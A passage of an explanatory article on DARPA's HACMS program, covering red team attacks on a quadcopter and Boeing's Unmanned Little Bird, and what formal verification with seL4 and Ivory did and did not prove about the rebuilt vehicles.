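# The DARPA HACMS red team exercises and what they showed about formally verified software

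## The rules of the test and the first break-ins, 2012 to 2013

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) from August 2012 until the spring of 2017. Researchers and engineers rewrote much of the software of several vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter and a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, using techniques that allow mathematical proofs about what code can and cannot do. DARPA also paid professional attackers to break into the vehicles, once before the rewriting began and again at the end of each stage. Security engineers call these planned attacks red team exercises.

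DARPA's official program page, *HACMS*, describes the aim as technology for building "high-assurance" cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control, such as cars, pacemakers and aircraft. DARPA defines high assurance to mean that the software does what it should and satisfies suitable safety and security properties.

The worry behind this was fairly new. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account by the three people who managed it, describes how the computer scientists Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage found four ways in 2011 to replace a car's software without touching the car, including a doctored song for the CD player. The usual response is to patch that hole and wait for the next one. Patching a vehicle can be slow because it may require lengthy re-testing or a recall, as Kathleen Fisher, the first program manager, told prospective contractors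 in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012).

That briefing laid out four and a half years of work in three phases of 18 months. Several groups of builders, the Blue Teams, would do the rewriting. Those who worked on aircraft formed the Air Team, which consisted of Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software firm Galois, the University of Minnesota and an Australian research group, Trustworthy Systems. They shared a budget of 18 million dollars, according to *SMACCM*, Trustworthy Systems' project page. Other Blue Teams worked on ground vehicles.

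Each team had two vehicles. The Air Team's first was a quadcopter with open-source software that every researcher in the program could study and modify. The rebuilt version was called the SMACCMcopter. The second was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird (ULB), a helicopter 32 feet long and weighing 4,700 pounds, which only people with a connection to Boeing could work on. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. This arrangement got around the secrecy of military hardware and tested whether engineers who had not invented the tools could use them.

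### What a proof covers

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that software, or a model of it, meets its specification. "Formal methods" is the broader term for such techniques, and the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes them as the gold standard for high-assurance software.

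The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), contains an example small enough to follow from end to end. Galois supplied a program that makes a light blink. The program has two threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side, and each thread switches the current to one pin of a chip. Under its specification, which is a few lines long, both pins start off. One thread then switches pin 14 on and off forever, the other does the same with pin 15, and their steps may mix in any order.

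The analysts translated the program's actual code into the notation of the specification and used a checker to test whether the specification permits everything the program could do to the pins. The checker found no exceptions, and this is the proof that the program meets the specification.

In an ordinary test, someone would have run the program for a while and watched the light. The proof covers every order in which the two threads can take turns, including orders that might occur only once a year. But it covers only the properties in the specification, which doesn't include timing, so a program that blinked the light a hundred times too fast would still pass. The analysts also had to write their own model of the pins and the threading library, and if that model is wrong, the proof doesn't guarantee how the real chip will behave.

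The proofs varied widely in strength across the rebuilt vehicles. At the strong end, seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had a proof of full correctness. At the weak end was code written in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out memory errors but does not guarantee that a program does the right thing.

### The attackers

The Red Team had three members. Draper Laboratory, a not-for-profit engineering laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the contract. Assured Information Security (AIS), a company that breaks into clients' systems to find their weaknesses, did most of the penetration testing. Draper and Oxford University handled the formal analysis. Oxford improved its checker, FDR, and Draper wrote tools that turn designs and program code into models FDR can read. They used these formal tools mainly on the Blue Teams' new Ivory code, so the break-ins on the original vehicles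 were conventional penetration testing.

Draper Laboratory describes five steps in AIS's work. The testers first read the manuals and design documents and watched the system in normal use. Next they reviewed the design by building a reference model of it, and guessed where its makers had probably taken shortcuts because they were short of time or memory. In the third step they took the software and hardware apart to see how the pieces fitted together. They then probed the components one by one and recorded the data passing between them. Finally, they searched for vulnerabilities, with a test case tailored to each suspected weakness, such as unchecked input or a command channel that does not verify the sender. What the testers learned at any step could send them back to an earlier one. The program called this open-ended search an assessment.

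The two sides were on friendly terms. Fisher recalls in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the Red Team sat in on the design meetings. This gave the attackers knowledge of the design that few outsiders would have. They passed their findings to the Blue Teams, who fixed what they could in the next phase. DARPA paid both the builders and the people who judged their work, so the Red Team was not an independent auditor in the usual sense.

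### What the attackers could and could not do

Fisher and colleagues state the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker has and can do. The attackers had no physical access to the vehicle, but they had complete knowledge of its architecture, design process and source code. They had six weeks for the first round.

"No physical access" applied only to the attack itself. During those six weeks the Red Team had unrestricted use of the vehicles and could take an aircraft apart to learn how it worked, but the break-in that counted had to be carried out from a distance. The program's managers chose remote attacks because one attacker can strike many vehicles over a wide area at once, while sabotage by hand requires someone at each vehicle.

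Under the 2012 briefing, an attack would count as successful if the Red Team ran code of its choosing on the vehicle, made the sensors deliver false readings, or stopped the users from achieving their mission. If the outer defences failed, the attackers could then communicate directly with the control systems. In the briefing, they were also told to concentrate on components that the program's researchers had built, which is sensible in a test of new methods but leaves the rest of a vehicle less thoroughly searched.

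Several things lay outside the test, and later claims about the vehicles depend on them.

The tests excluded hardware. To keep the program manageable, the managers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The exercises therefore provide no evidence on whether it would have withstood an attack. The proofs do not address this either, because DARPA had asked only for proof that the code behaves well on hardware that matches its written description.

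The rules also excluded jamming. Nobody can block access to the radio spectrum, so an attacker with a strong enough transmitter can always drown out the operator or flood the receiver with messages. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the Air Team's account of its work, describes the weaker requirement the team settled for, which was that the aircraft should detect the loss of its link and then respond as its operators had specified.

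The Air Team also assumed that an authorized user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. It reasoned that designers should not limit in advance what a legitimate military operator may do. An attacker who steals the operator's identity can therefore give any order too, and the team conceded that there is no straightforward defence against this.

Draper Laboratory records an early decision to put many aspects of communications security out of scope. This exclusion is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, because the radio link is the obvious way in for an attacker with no physical access. The Air Team encrypted the link and required the aircraft to reject unauthorized commands, but its security argument for the quadcopter assumed that the cryptography was strong, that it was implemented correctly and that nobody could guess the key (Klein, Andronick and colleagues,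 *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, 2018). The decision came up again in the Red Team's final findings in 2017.

### The first break-ins

DARPA wanted to measure how easily attackers could break into the vehicles before anyone had improved them. The plan called for assessments of the open platforms by the third month and of the military ones by the sixth. Work began in August 2012, and in February 2013 Trustworthy Systems noted in its project log that the Red Team had taken control of all the research platforms in their original state. The group was pleased because it could now show that its own software stopped attacks known to work.

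Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers connected to the quadcopter while it was airborne, instructed it to ignore its legitimate operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves as if they were the operator. Cofer and colleagues add that this was one of several attacks that worked. The aircraft's messages were unencrypted, which made hijacking simple, and flooding it with messages was also effective.

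This result is weak evidence about formal methods. The quadcopter was a hobbyist's machine with almost no security, and ordinary encryption and authentication, without proofs, would have fixed its most serious vulnerabilities. The result did provide a concrete attack to repeat against the rebuilt version.

The helicopter is the more telling case because, according to the later case study *HACMS* (which shares its title with DARPA's program page), Boeing's engineers were confident that the aircraft was immune to cyber-attack. Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team compromised it within an hour. The team got in through configuration mistakes and memory faults involving software that Boeing had taken from other suppliers. A memory fault lets a program read or write outside its allotted memory, which a skilled attacker can often use to take control of the computer.

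The ULB has two main computers. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and manages the camera, and the flight computer stabilizes and steers the aircraft. The original mission computer software was a single application of 87,000 lines of code running on Linux, a general-purpose operating system. DARPA says the attackers first got into the helicopter's computer system, reached the flight computer from there with little trouble, and then "owned the entire system". According to Klein and colleagues, the Red Team could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere.

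These attackers had the source code and the documents, and a real adversary would probably have needed much longer than an hour to find the same faults. Sources disagree slightly about when the helicopter break-in happened. DARPA's case study places it after the success with the rebuilt quadcopter. Klein and colleagues date it to 2013, and Cofer and colleagues put it at the beginning of the program, which fits the schedule in the 2012 briefing. The earlier date is very likely right.

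The aircraft had flown safely for years, but the red team compromised it quickly. Klein and colleagues remark that it was designed for safety rather than security, and Fisher and colleagues explain why a safe design is not necessarily secure. Safety engineering traditionally treats failures as random and independent. If two safeguards each fail once in ten thousand flights for unrelated reasons, both will fail together about once in a hundred million flights, which a designer can reasonably accept. That estimate holds for failures caused by weather, wear or chance, but an attacker who knows which input disables each safeguard can make both fail on the next flight.

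Testing can also miss a fault in a third-party component, which may stay hidden through years of normal flying if no legitimate device ever sends the malformed data that triggers it. An attacker sends that data deliberately. Because all the mission software was in one application, there was little inside the computer to contain the damage, so a fault in a part that had nothing to do with flying could give the attacker access to parts that did.

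Fisher and colleagues suspect that the quadcopter's manufacturer cared more about making sure somebody could always control the aircraft than about keeping the wrong people out. That is the safer choice when a hobbyist's radio link drops over a crowded park, but it also helps attackers, because the aircraft will accept a new pilot with few checks.

The Red Team gave the Blue Teams written reports of what it had found on each vehicle. Some of the vulnerabilities were not pursued because they fell outside the program's objectives. The Blue Teams used the rest to decide which parts of the software to secure first.

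## The rebuilt software and the attack from inside, 2013 to 2015

The Air Team handed its first rebuilt quadcopter to the Red Team 16 months into the program. The original had run all its software as one block. Fisher and colleagues write that in the first six months the engineers moved to a slightly more powerful processor, split the software into separate tasks and ran them on a real-time operating system, which makes sure urgent tasks run on time. They also added a layer between the autopilot and the hardware, so the same autopilot code could run on the old board or the new one. Then they began to replace the old code.

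Trustworthy Systems supplied a new real-time operating system, eChronos, which was flying the quadcopter by January 2014. Galois created the Ivory programming language and used it to rewrite much of the other software, including flight control and communication with the ground station. The team also added a module to detect message flooding, an attack that had worked against the original aircraft.

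### What Ivory rules out

Programmers usually write software for small embedded computers in C, which does little to prevent memory faults like those that had let the Red Team into the helicopter. In a classic fault, the buffer overrun, a program copies incoming data into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

Ivory leaves out the features of C that make such mistakes possible. Cofer and colleagues list the main restrictions. Arrays have a fixed length, and a pointer must always point to something. Programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses or request more memory while they run. If a programmer converts a number to a type that might not hold it, the code must supply a default for values that don't fit. Code that obeys these rules is then translated automatically into C.

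Programming under these rules could be tedious, but Ivory is embedded in Haskell, a more expressive language that programmers can use to generate Ivory code. The engineers used linear algebra to describe the filters that estimate the quadcopter's motion from its sensors, and the tools turned that description into safe C that closely resembled handwritten loops.

None of this checks the algebra. An autopilot that turned left whenever the operator ordered a right turn could be perfectly good Ivory.

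### Three proofs and six weeks of attack

The rebuilt quadcopter, the SMACCMcopter, had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. It could stay stable and hold its altitude and heading, but its waypoint navigation, which flies the aircraft through a list of GPS positions, was only about 80% functional. This makes the comparison with the original slightly uneven, because an attacker can't exploit missing features.

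Fisher and colleagues report that the Air Team proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory safe, so attacks that depend on memory errors do not work.
- The aircraft drops any message that is malformed or fails authentication.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the aircraft.

The property about valid messages covers only messages that arrive, so jamming does not violate it. It also requires the aircraft to obey only "eventually", with no deadline, so an aircraft that climbed ten minutes after being ordered to would still satisfy it.

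The protection against forged messages depends partly on cryptography. Cofer and colleagues explain how Resolute, one of the team's analysis tools, handles a similar claim, that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. The argument depends on the encryption algorithm being correct and on commands passing through the decryption component before the aircraft executes them. Resolute checks the second condition by tracing the flow of messages through a model of the design.

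The Red Team then had six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, again with the source code and all the design documents, but did not succeed. Fisher and colleagues quote a penetration tester at DARPA who called the SMACCMcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". But DARPA had funded the work, and the typical hobby drone set a low standard. The Red Team's failure is stronger evidence, because the team had taken control of the original quadcopter after a search of the same length.

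Draper Laboratory says that the end-of-phase assessments and regular collaboration with the Blue Teams led to the removal of "many additional vulnerabilities" across the program. Its final report does not break them down by vehicle or phase.

### The replayed message

Some details of one flaw are public. While preparing to model the quadcopter's communication code, Red Team analysts noticed that an early version was vulnerable to a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and resends it later.

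Authentication shows that whoever created a message held the secret key and that nobody has altered the message since. An exact copy of a genuine message passes both tests. Suppose an attacker records the radio traffic while the operator orders the aircraft to descend, then resends it when the aircraft is close to the ground. The attacker doesn't need the key or have to decrypt anything, since watching the aircraft may be enough to work out what the message did.

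The usual defence against replayed messages is to number each message and have the receiver reject any number it has already received. O'Halloran (2015), who worked at Oxford, shows in *Verifying Critical Cyber-Physical Systems After Deployment* how this can fail when there are two channels, using a simplified example based on an early version of the quadcopter's software. The aircraft receives encrypted messages from the ground station on one channel and from a safety controller on another. The second channel's software is a copy of the first's, so it accepts messages recorded from the ground station. Numbering does not help if each channel keeps its own count, because the second channel has no record of the messages received on the first.

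O'Halloran gave the model an intruder who could replay a transmission on the other channel or ignore it. The specification required the aircraft, once it had started accepting messages from one channel, to accept none from the other. Oxford's checker, FDR, found a sequence of events that broke this rule. Draper Laboratory says its tools also found the attack in a model extracted from the C code that the Ivory tools had generated.

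People had already found the flaw when they wrote the rule for the checker, so they knew what to look for. The exercise shows that the tools can detect a replay attack once someone has thought to write a rule against it. The Air Team's three properties do not rule out such an attack, because a replayed message is authentic and well formed, and an aircraft that obeys it satisfies all three.

Draper Laboratory gives no date for the discovery. O'Halloran's paper appeared in 2015, so the analysts had made it by then.

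### A second computer and an untrusted camera

In the second phase, the Air Team made the quadcopter more like Boeing's helicopter by giving it separate mission and flight computers, connected by a small internal network.

The team also put untrusted software on the mission computer. Builders can rarely replace everything in a real vehicle, so the verified parts have to keep working alongside old code that may contain faults. The team chose a camera application that ran on Linux, picked out objects of a given color and sent video to the ground. They gave this Linux system access to the drivers for the camera and the WiFi hardware.

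The seL4 kernel kept the two kinds of software apart. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges over the machine, and seL4 is unusually small, with about 10,000 lines of C. Fisher and colleagues estimate that it took two person-years to design and write, and 11 more to prove correct. The proof was about 480,000 lines long. Because proving the code correct took so much more work than writing it, the team verified the kernel thoroughly and confined Linux instead of trying to verify it.

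Programs on seL4 need permission for everything they do to one another. The kernel holds these permissions, which are called capabilities. Each capability refers to an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, and specifies how the program may use it. A program without a capability for another program's memory cannot write there. The access policy is the designers' choice of what each program may do to the others.

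Klein and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe two theorems about this arrangement, both of which require a suitable policy:

- **Integrity:** whatever a component does, including any request it makes to the kernel, it cannot modify data that the policy does not allow it to modify.
- **Authority confinement:** however the system develops, no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it.

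Without authority confinement, integrity would offer little protection, because an attacker could acquire new permissions and then use them. A related theorem shows that components cannot read one another's data without permission. It does not cover timing, so a component might still learn something about others from how long operations take.

The permissions also have to match the design. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in setting them up could open a path that the design doesn't include. The Australian group therefore built software that generates the setup from a description of the components, together with a proof that the two agree. By 2018 the group had also proved that a precise model of the start-up program sets up the objects and capabilities correctly, but had not yet proved this for the program's code.

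The theorems apply to particular versions of the kernel. In 2018, Klein and colleagues listed the complete set of proofs as current only for ARMv7, a processor family common in phones and small devices. For the ARM version with hypervisor extensions, which help a kernel host a guest operating system such as Linux, they listed only functional correctness, meaning that the code behaves as its specification predicts. The quadcopter's mission computer used an ARM processor, but the helicopter's original one used an x86 processor, the type in most desktop computers at the time. When someone on the seL4 mailing list asked in March 2016 whether practical software existed for running virtual machines on seL4 on x86, Gernot Heiser (2016) of the Australian group replied that the helicopter was flying exactly that. The helicopter's kernel therefore shared the verified design, but the full proof did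 not cover it.

### Inside the camera partition

In the second assessment, the Red Team again had six weeks for remote attacks. The researchers also gave it root access to the Linux partition, meaning full administrator control. The designers already assumed that an attacker could break into Linux, so this tested what an attacker could do next.

An attacker with root access to the quadcopter's Linux partition can run any program there, delete the camera software and read all the partition's data. But Linux runs as a guest of the seL4 kernel, so root access gives the attacker no special power over that kernel.

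The attacker might first try to overwrite the code that sends commands to the flight computer. The partition has no capability for the memory that holds this code, which belongs to another component, so the attempt fails under the integrity theorem. The attacker might then try to get the missing capability through requests to the kernel, but authority confinement prevents the partition from obtaining it.

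The remaining route on the quadcopter is the channel that the designers left open from the Linux partition to the cryptography component so that the camera application could send its results to the ground station. The attacker can put anything into this channel, including malformed data or a forged order to land. But the cryptography component forwards a command to the flight computer only if it passes authentication, which requires a key the attacker does not have. The key is in the cryptography component's memory, which the channel does not give access to.

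The kernel theorems do not cover this last step. Klein and colleagues assume that the cryptography component behaves correctly. It was written in Ivory, so malformed data should not corrupt its memory, but Ivory does not prove that the component's authentication check is correct. The attacker can also send false camera results to the ground station, which isolation does not prevent.

The attacker can also use the partition's own hardware. They can transmit over WiFi at will or let in accomplices, but WiFi traffic enters the Linux partition and can go further only through the cryptography component. Some devices can write directly to memory and so might bypass the kernel's controls. Klein and colleagues note that designers can restrict such devices with a separate hardware unit. The kernel proofs assume that this unit works correctly.

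On the helicopter, the open channel leads to the mission manager, a program that handles high-level flight tasks. Klein and colleagues say that an attacker in the camera partition could at worst send it incorrect data, which the mission manager validates before use. The mission manager was also written in Ivory, but no theorem guarantees that its validation catches every false value. A wrong reading might get through if it had the right format and fell within a believable range.

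Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the Red Team had not broken into either aircraft remotely. Even with root access, it could not leave the partition or disrupt either vehicle's operation. On the original helicopter, by contrast, the attackers had moved from the first computer to the flight computer with little trouble.

The Red Team also launched a full-scale attack from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. The attack destroyed the camera application, but all the functions needed for flight kept working. This flight was a demonstration, in which the attackers launched chosen attacks to show what the new software could withstand. The six-week search is better evidence because the attackers could try anything they could think of within the rules.

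Fisher later described the helicopter test in a video for Big Think. She said the attackers could "fork-bomb themselves", which means starting copies of a program until the system runs out of resources. This crashed their own process. The rest of the helicopter's software detected the crash and restarted the process, which brought the camera back. An attacker could therefore interrupt the camera repeatedly, which could ruin a surveillance mission even if the helicopter flew perfectly.

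In the same video, Fisher says that the researchers had verified that the ground-station code was functionally correct. Klein and colleagues claim only that the communication code was written in Ivory. Their account is more technical and probably more accurate.

### The helicopter after each phase

The helicopter changed more slowly than the quadcopter. In the first phase, Boeing's engineers ran the old mission software and its Linux system unchanged inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer hosted by seL4. This setup was working by March 2014. Klein and colleagues say that running a system in a virtual machine adds no security or reliability by itself. With everything in one compartment, an attacker who breaks in still controls all the software that sends commands to the flight computer. This phase prepared for the next step, in which the engineers divided the software into compartments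 and limited what could pass between them.

In the second phase, the developers rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory and added new components for authentication and permissions. The helicopter follows a military standard that lets any compatible ground station control any compatible aircraft, with different levels of authority for tasks such as pointing the camera and setting a new route. Cofer and colleagues modeled these rules and used their checker, AGREE, to verify that the aircraft ignores messages from stations without enough authority.

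The helicopter flew with seL4 on its mission computer in July 2015. According to Fisher and colleagues, this was 18 months ahead of the original plan, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled.

There is little public evidence about the helicopter's security after the first phase. Fisher and colleagues describe the Red Team's assessment after that phase only for the quadcopter. Cofer and colleagues say that the Red Team assessed the upgraded portions of the vehicles after every phase and found no exploitable vulnerabilities in those portions of either aircraft. Avionics Magazine likewise reported in May 2016 that the hackers had not broken into anything the program developed. But after the first phase, the new portion of the helicopter's mission computer was little more than seL4 and the software that hosted the virtual machine. The faults that had let the attackers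 in within an hour may still have been present in the old software, which neither statement covers.

The Air Team also published a 314-page final report, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2017). In the shorter accounts, the first specific result for the helicopter after the break-in on its original software is the root-access test of 2015.

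## The helicopter attacked in flight and the faults that remained, 2016 to 2017

In May 2016 Boeing's helicopter had new software only on its mission computer. The next milestone was to re-engineer the flight computer and test it in flight in early 2017, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

The flight computer originally ran a 20,000-line C program that repeated its tasks 50 times a second. Cofer and colleagues report that Boeing moved it to VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system, which roughly doubled the amount of code. In Phase 3 the engineers used Ivory to rewrite the input and output code and the outer loops of the control system. Outer loops work out where the aircraft should be heading, while inner loops make the fast corrections that keep it stable.

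Both aircraft also received geofencing, which Fisher and colleagues describe as a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area, whether the threat is an attacker or an ordinary bug. It was a second line of defense if an attack got through. The helicopter also received software that determines whether it is on the ground. Fisher and colleagues say that both modules had proofs of functional correctness and that seL4 protected them from tampering.

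### What the proofs covered

By the end of Phase 3, the new software controlled most of the helicopter, but only a few parts of that software had proofs of correct behavior.

| Part of the final helicopter | Assurance behind it |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel on the mission computer | Proof of the shared design, though the full proof did not cover the x86 version |
| Geofencing and ground detection | Proof that the code meets its specification |
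| Code that passes messages between seL4 components | Proof for some types of connection |
| Communication, cryptography and mission manager | Ivory: memory safety only |
| Flight computer's outer loops, input and output | Ivory: memory safety only |
| Networking code on the mission computer | None: ordinary C |
| Camera and data-logging partitions | None: ordinary Linux |
| VxWorks and the rest of the flight software | None |
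| Most of the build tool | None |

The flight computer had to run VxWorks because of its hardware. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, running seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Their argument depends on the mission computer forwarding only legitimate commands, which no proof guaranteed. The flight computer also reads sensors, so a forged GPS signal might reach it without passing through seL4.

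In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein and colleagues make a similar argument about the networking code, which combined newly written C with existing libraries. An attacker who took it over could alter or insert packets, but encryption would prevent them from forging an order. They could presumably still block genuine orders.

The unverified build tool is harder to excuse, because it produced the software image for the whole aircraft. It read a model of the architecture and generated the settings and connecting code. If it misread the model, the aircraft could have a connection the designers never intended. The Australian group's proof that the kernel setup matches the component description would not help if that description was wrong.

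No theorem covered the whole helicopter. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that the connection between their proofs and the wider argument for the aircraft's security "remains informal". They believed a complete theorem was feasible.

Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins made a stronger claim at a press briefing in 2017. He said the team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit, according to *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017). The proofs listed above do not support that claim for a whole aircraft. In a paper published the next year, he and his colleagues claimed provable security only against "many classes of cyber-attack".

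### Two attacks in the air

In February 2017, Klein and colleagues write, the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew itself around the nearby hills. The Federal Aviation Administration required a safety pilot, who sat aboard but did not touch the controls. The flight was a demonstration rather than an assessment, and during it malicious software attacked the mission computer from two directions.

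Both attacks started inside the aircraft, so they went beyond the program's original threat model, in which the attacker had no physical access. One represented a disloyal maintenance worker, and the other a compromised supplier whose camera arrived with malicious software already installed.

The maintenance attack used the USB socket that normally holds a drive for recording flight data. An infected device in that socket passed a virus to the data-logging software. On the old system, the virus then spread to the camera-control software and made the camera stow itself. McKenna explains that losing the camera means abandoning any mission that depends on it for guidance. The camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that point.

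On the new system, the data logger and the camera software each had their own partition and their own copy of Linux. The virus did not spread beyond the data logger, so the camera kept working.

In the supplier attack, the malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into airspace that was off limits for the test, but this attack failed too. Fisher and colleagues credit the new Phase 3 functions together with the earlier improvements. It is therefore unclear whether the flight tested the geofence, because the partition may have stopped the attack first. A camera that sent false coordinates inside the permitted area might have been harder to stop, since the camera was allowed to guide the aircraft, but the accounts mention no such attempt.

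The team ran a similar comparison on the quadcopter. McKenna reports that the attackers entered through an unprotected WiFi link and exploited a memory flaw to replace the encryption keys with their own. They could then disrupt the video and fly the aircraft from their own ground station. On the partitioned version, they could interrupt only the camera.

Klein and colleagues argue that anyone willing to risk a cyber-attack in flight with a person aboard must have seen a dramatic change in the aircraft's security. The flight shows how confident the builders were, but the safety pilot could disable and override the autonomous functions.

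Klein and colleagues date the demonstration flight to February 2017, but a slide in Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, has the label "April 2017" for HACMS without explaining what happened then. Cofer and colleagues mention several flights with attacks, so both dates could be right. Like Klein and colleagues, they describe a single safety pilot, although the helicopter has room for two.

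It is also uncertain who carried out the attacks. McKenna says that the Red Team built the USB virus. Cofer and colleagues mention a separate team of "attackers" in the quadcopter flights but do not identify the helicopter's attackers. Klein and colleagues attribute the helicopter attack to the Red Team, which they say had root access to the camera partition. They may be combining the flight with the Red Team's earlier root-access assessment.

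### What the Red Team still found

The final assessment was a separate exercise and covered ground vehicles as well as aircraft. Draper Laboratory says the program chose a new vehicle at the start of Phase 3. The Red Team found substantial vulnerabilities in that vehicle's original software, as it had in every other vehicle's.

The rebuilt vehicles did much better. Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team as concluding that they resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". The Red Team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed in the last phase. Ivory and seL4 are supposed to rule out memory corruption and isolation failures, so this is good evidence that they worked as intended.

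Draper Laboratory credits the Blue Teams with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". It also says vulnerabilities remained, which it sorts into specification weaknesses, communication weaknesses and toolchain misuse.

A specification weakness is a mismatch between the written specification and what people wanted. Draper Laboratory gives two examples, without naming either vehicle. One of the aircraft violated its geofence, and the Red Team found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software modeled braking poorly.

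A geofence can fail in this way even if its code has no bugs. For example, if the specification tells the aircraft to turn back when it reaches the boundary, a fast helicopter would cross the boundary while turning, even though its software followed the specification. This is only one possibility, since Draper does not explain what went wrong.

*High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017), Carnegie Mellon University's final report of another HACMS project, gives the mathematics of an emergency-brake monitor that the university's team installed on a robot and a car. The report does not link this monitor to the crash the Red Team caused, so the example below shows only how such a braking failure can happen.

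The monitor regularly checks the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at a steady speed, the condition for driving on simplifies to:

distance > v² / 2b + εv

Here v is the vehicle's speed, b is the deceleration its brakes can produce and ε is the longest time between checks. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the vehicle travels before the next check. The full condition also allows for acceleration and moving obstacles.

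The university's team used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a vehicle following the full model never hits an obstacle while moving. Even this guarantee is weaker than "no collisions", because a robot that stops in the path of a truck and is hit still satisfies it.

Suppose, for example, that the vehicle is traveling at 10 meters per second and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. In the model, the brakes can slow the vehicle by 5 meters per second every second. The vehicle therefore needs 11 meters, 10 for braking and 1 for the delay between checks. At one check the obstacle is 11.5 meters away, so the monitor lets the vehicle continue. At the next it is 10.5 meters away, and the monitor applies the brakes. If the brakes work as modeled, the vehicle stops half a meter from the obstacle.

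If the ground is wet and the vehicle slows only half as quickly, it needs 20 meters to stop but has only 10.5, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.9 meters per second, or 25 kilometers per hour. The proof is still valid and the code still meets its specification, but the value of b was wrong for that surface, and the proof does not include a test of it against the real brakes. An attacker who knew this could order the vehicle to drive fast wherever its brakes were weakest.

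Carnegie Mellon University's tools can also generate checks that trigger an emergency stop when a vehicle no longer behaves like its model. The stop helps with many other errors, but it is little use if the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can.

The university's own demonstration exposed another bad assumption. The monitor relied on the GPS signal being correct, and when an attacker supplied a false one, the robot ran over a traffic cone. The team then added software that compared the GPS and wheel sensor readings, so the robot could detect the false signal and stop in time.

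Fisher and colleagues describe a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. The programming-language researcher John Regehr reported in 2011 that random testing had found 325 bugs in compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware.

Draper Laboratory calls the communication weaknesses unsurprising, given the early decision to leave much of communications security out of scope. The Red Team generally looked for links without authentication or encryption, which could let an attacker read, alter or insert messages. Draper gives no examples of the final weaknesses and does not say whether any were this serious. A flaw that revealed an aircraft's position would matter much less than one that let an attacker give it orders.

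The last group is toolchain misuse. Draper Laboratory found that non-experts could not always tell which uses of a tool the proofs covered, so they might build an insecure system while believing its guarantees were stronger than they were. For example, an engineer might assume that an authentication check is correct because it is written in Ivory.

The Red Team's finding qualifies one of the program's main successes. Boeing's engineers did the work on the helicopter with some support from the researchers, and Cofer and colleagues take this as evidence that developers of military systems can use the tools. The engineers were able to build a working aircraft with them, but the finding suggests that developers without a background in formal methods may need help to understand exactly what the tools guarantee.

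### Whether the two accounts agree

The builders' statement that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft is narrow. It applies only to aircraft, while Draper Laboratory's findings cover all the vehicles, so the braking fault does not contradict it. It also excludes old code and any weakness that an attacker could not exploit. The builders may also have treated communication flaws as out of scope, although the Air Team had written much of the aircraft's communication software itself.

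The geofence violation is harder to reconcile with the builders' statement. The Air Team added geofencing in Phase 3, so it was part of the re-engineered software, and its whole purpose was to keep the aircraft inside the boundary. The builders could reply that the code met its specification and the specification was wrong. That would be a fair defense of the proof, but the aircraft would still have left its permitted area. Alternatively, an attacker may not have been able to cause the violation deliberately, in which case the builders' wording would be accurate.

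Draper Laboratory left the details to separate Vehicle Security Assessment Reports. Its public summary does not identify the aircraft that crossed its boundary or the vehicles that had the communication weaknesses. It also omits how far the aircraft went, whether an attacker could cause the crossing at will, and whether anyone fixed the fault. The 314-page final report by Cofer and colleagues, which Trustworthy Systems lists as available online, is more likely to contain the geofence's exact specification, which would show what the proof guaranteed.

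## How the results have been used as evidence, 2015 to 2026

The press was calling the vehicles hack-proof before the Red Team had finished attacking them. One early article, *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, was published by AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals. Its main source was Fisher, then the program manager, who told the magazine that the systems were "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks". This is a narrower claim than the headline, because an aircraft that is immune to every attack exploiting a memory error could still obey a replayed message.

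DARPA's leaders were cautious too. In Popular Science's *How DARPA Is Prepping For The Next Cyberwar*, director Arati Prabhakar and her deputy, Steven Walker, stress that no code is unhackable. The magazine presents HACMS as a way to make code less hackable.

In February 2015 the CBS program *60 Minutes* showed engineers from Galois hijacking a quadcopter. According to Trustworthy Systems, the broadcast left out the other half of the demonstration, in which the new software defeated the same attack.

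### "Key parts" of a helicopter

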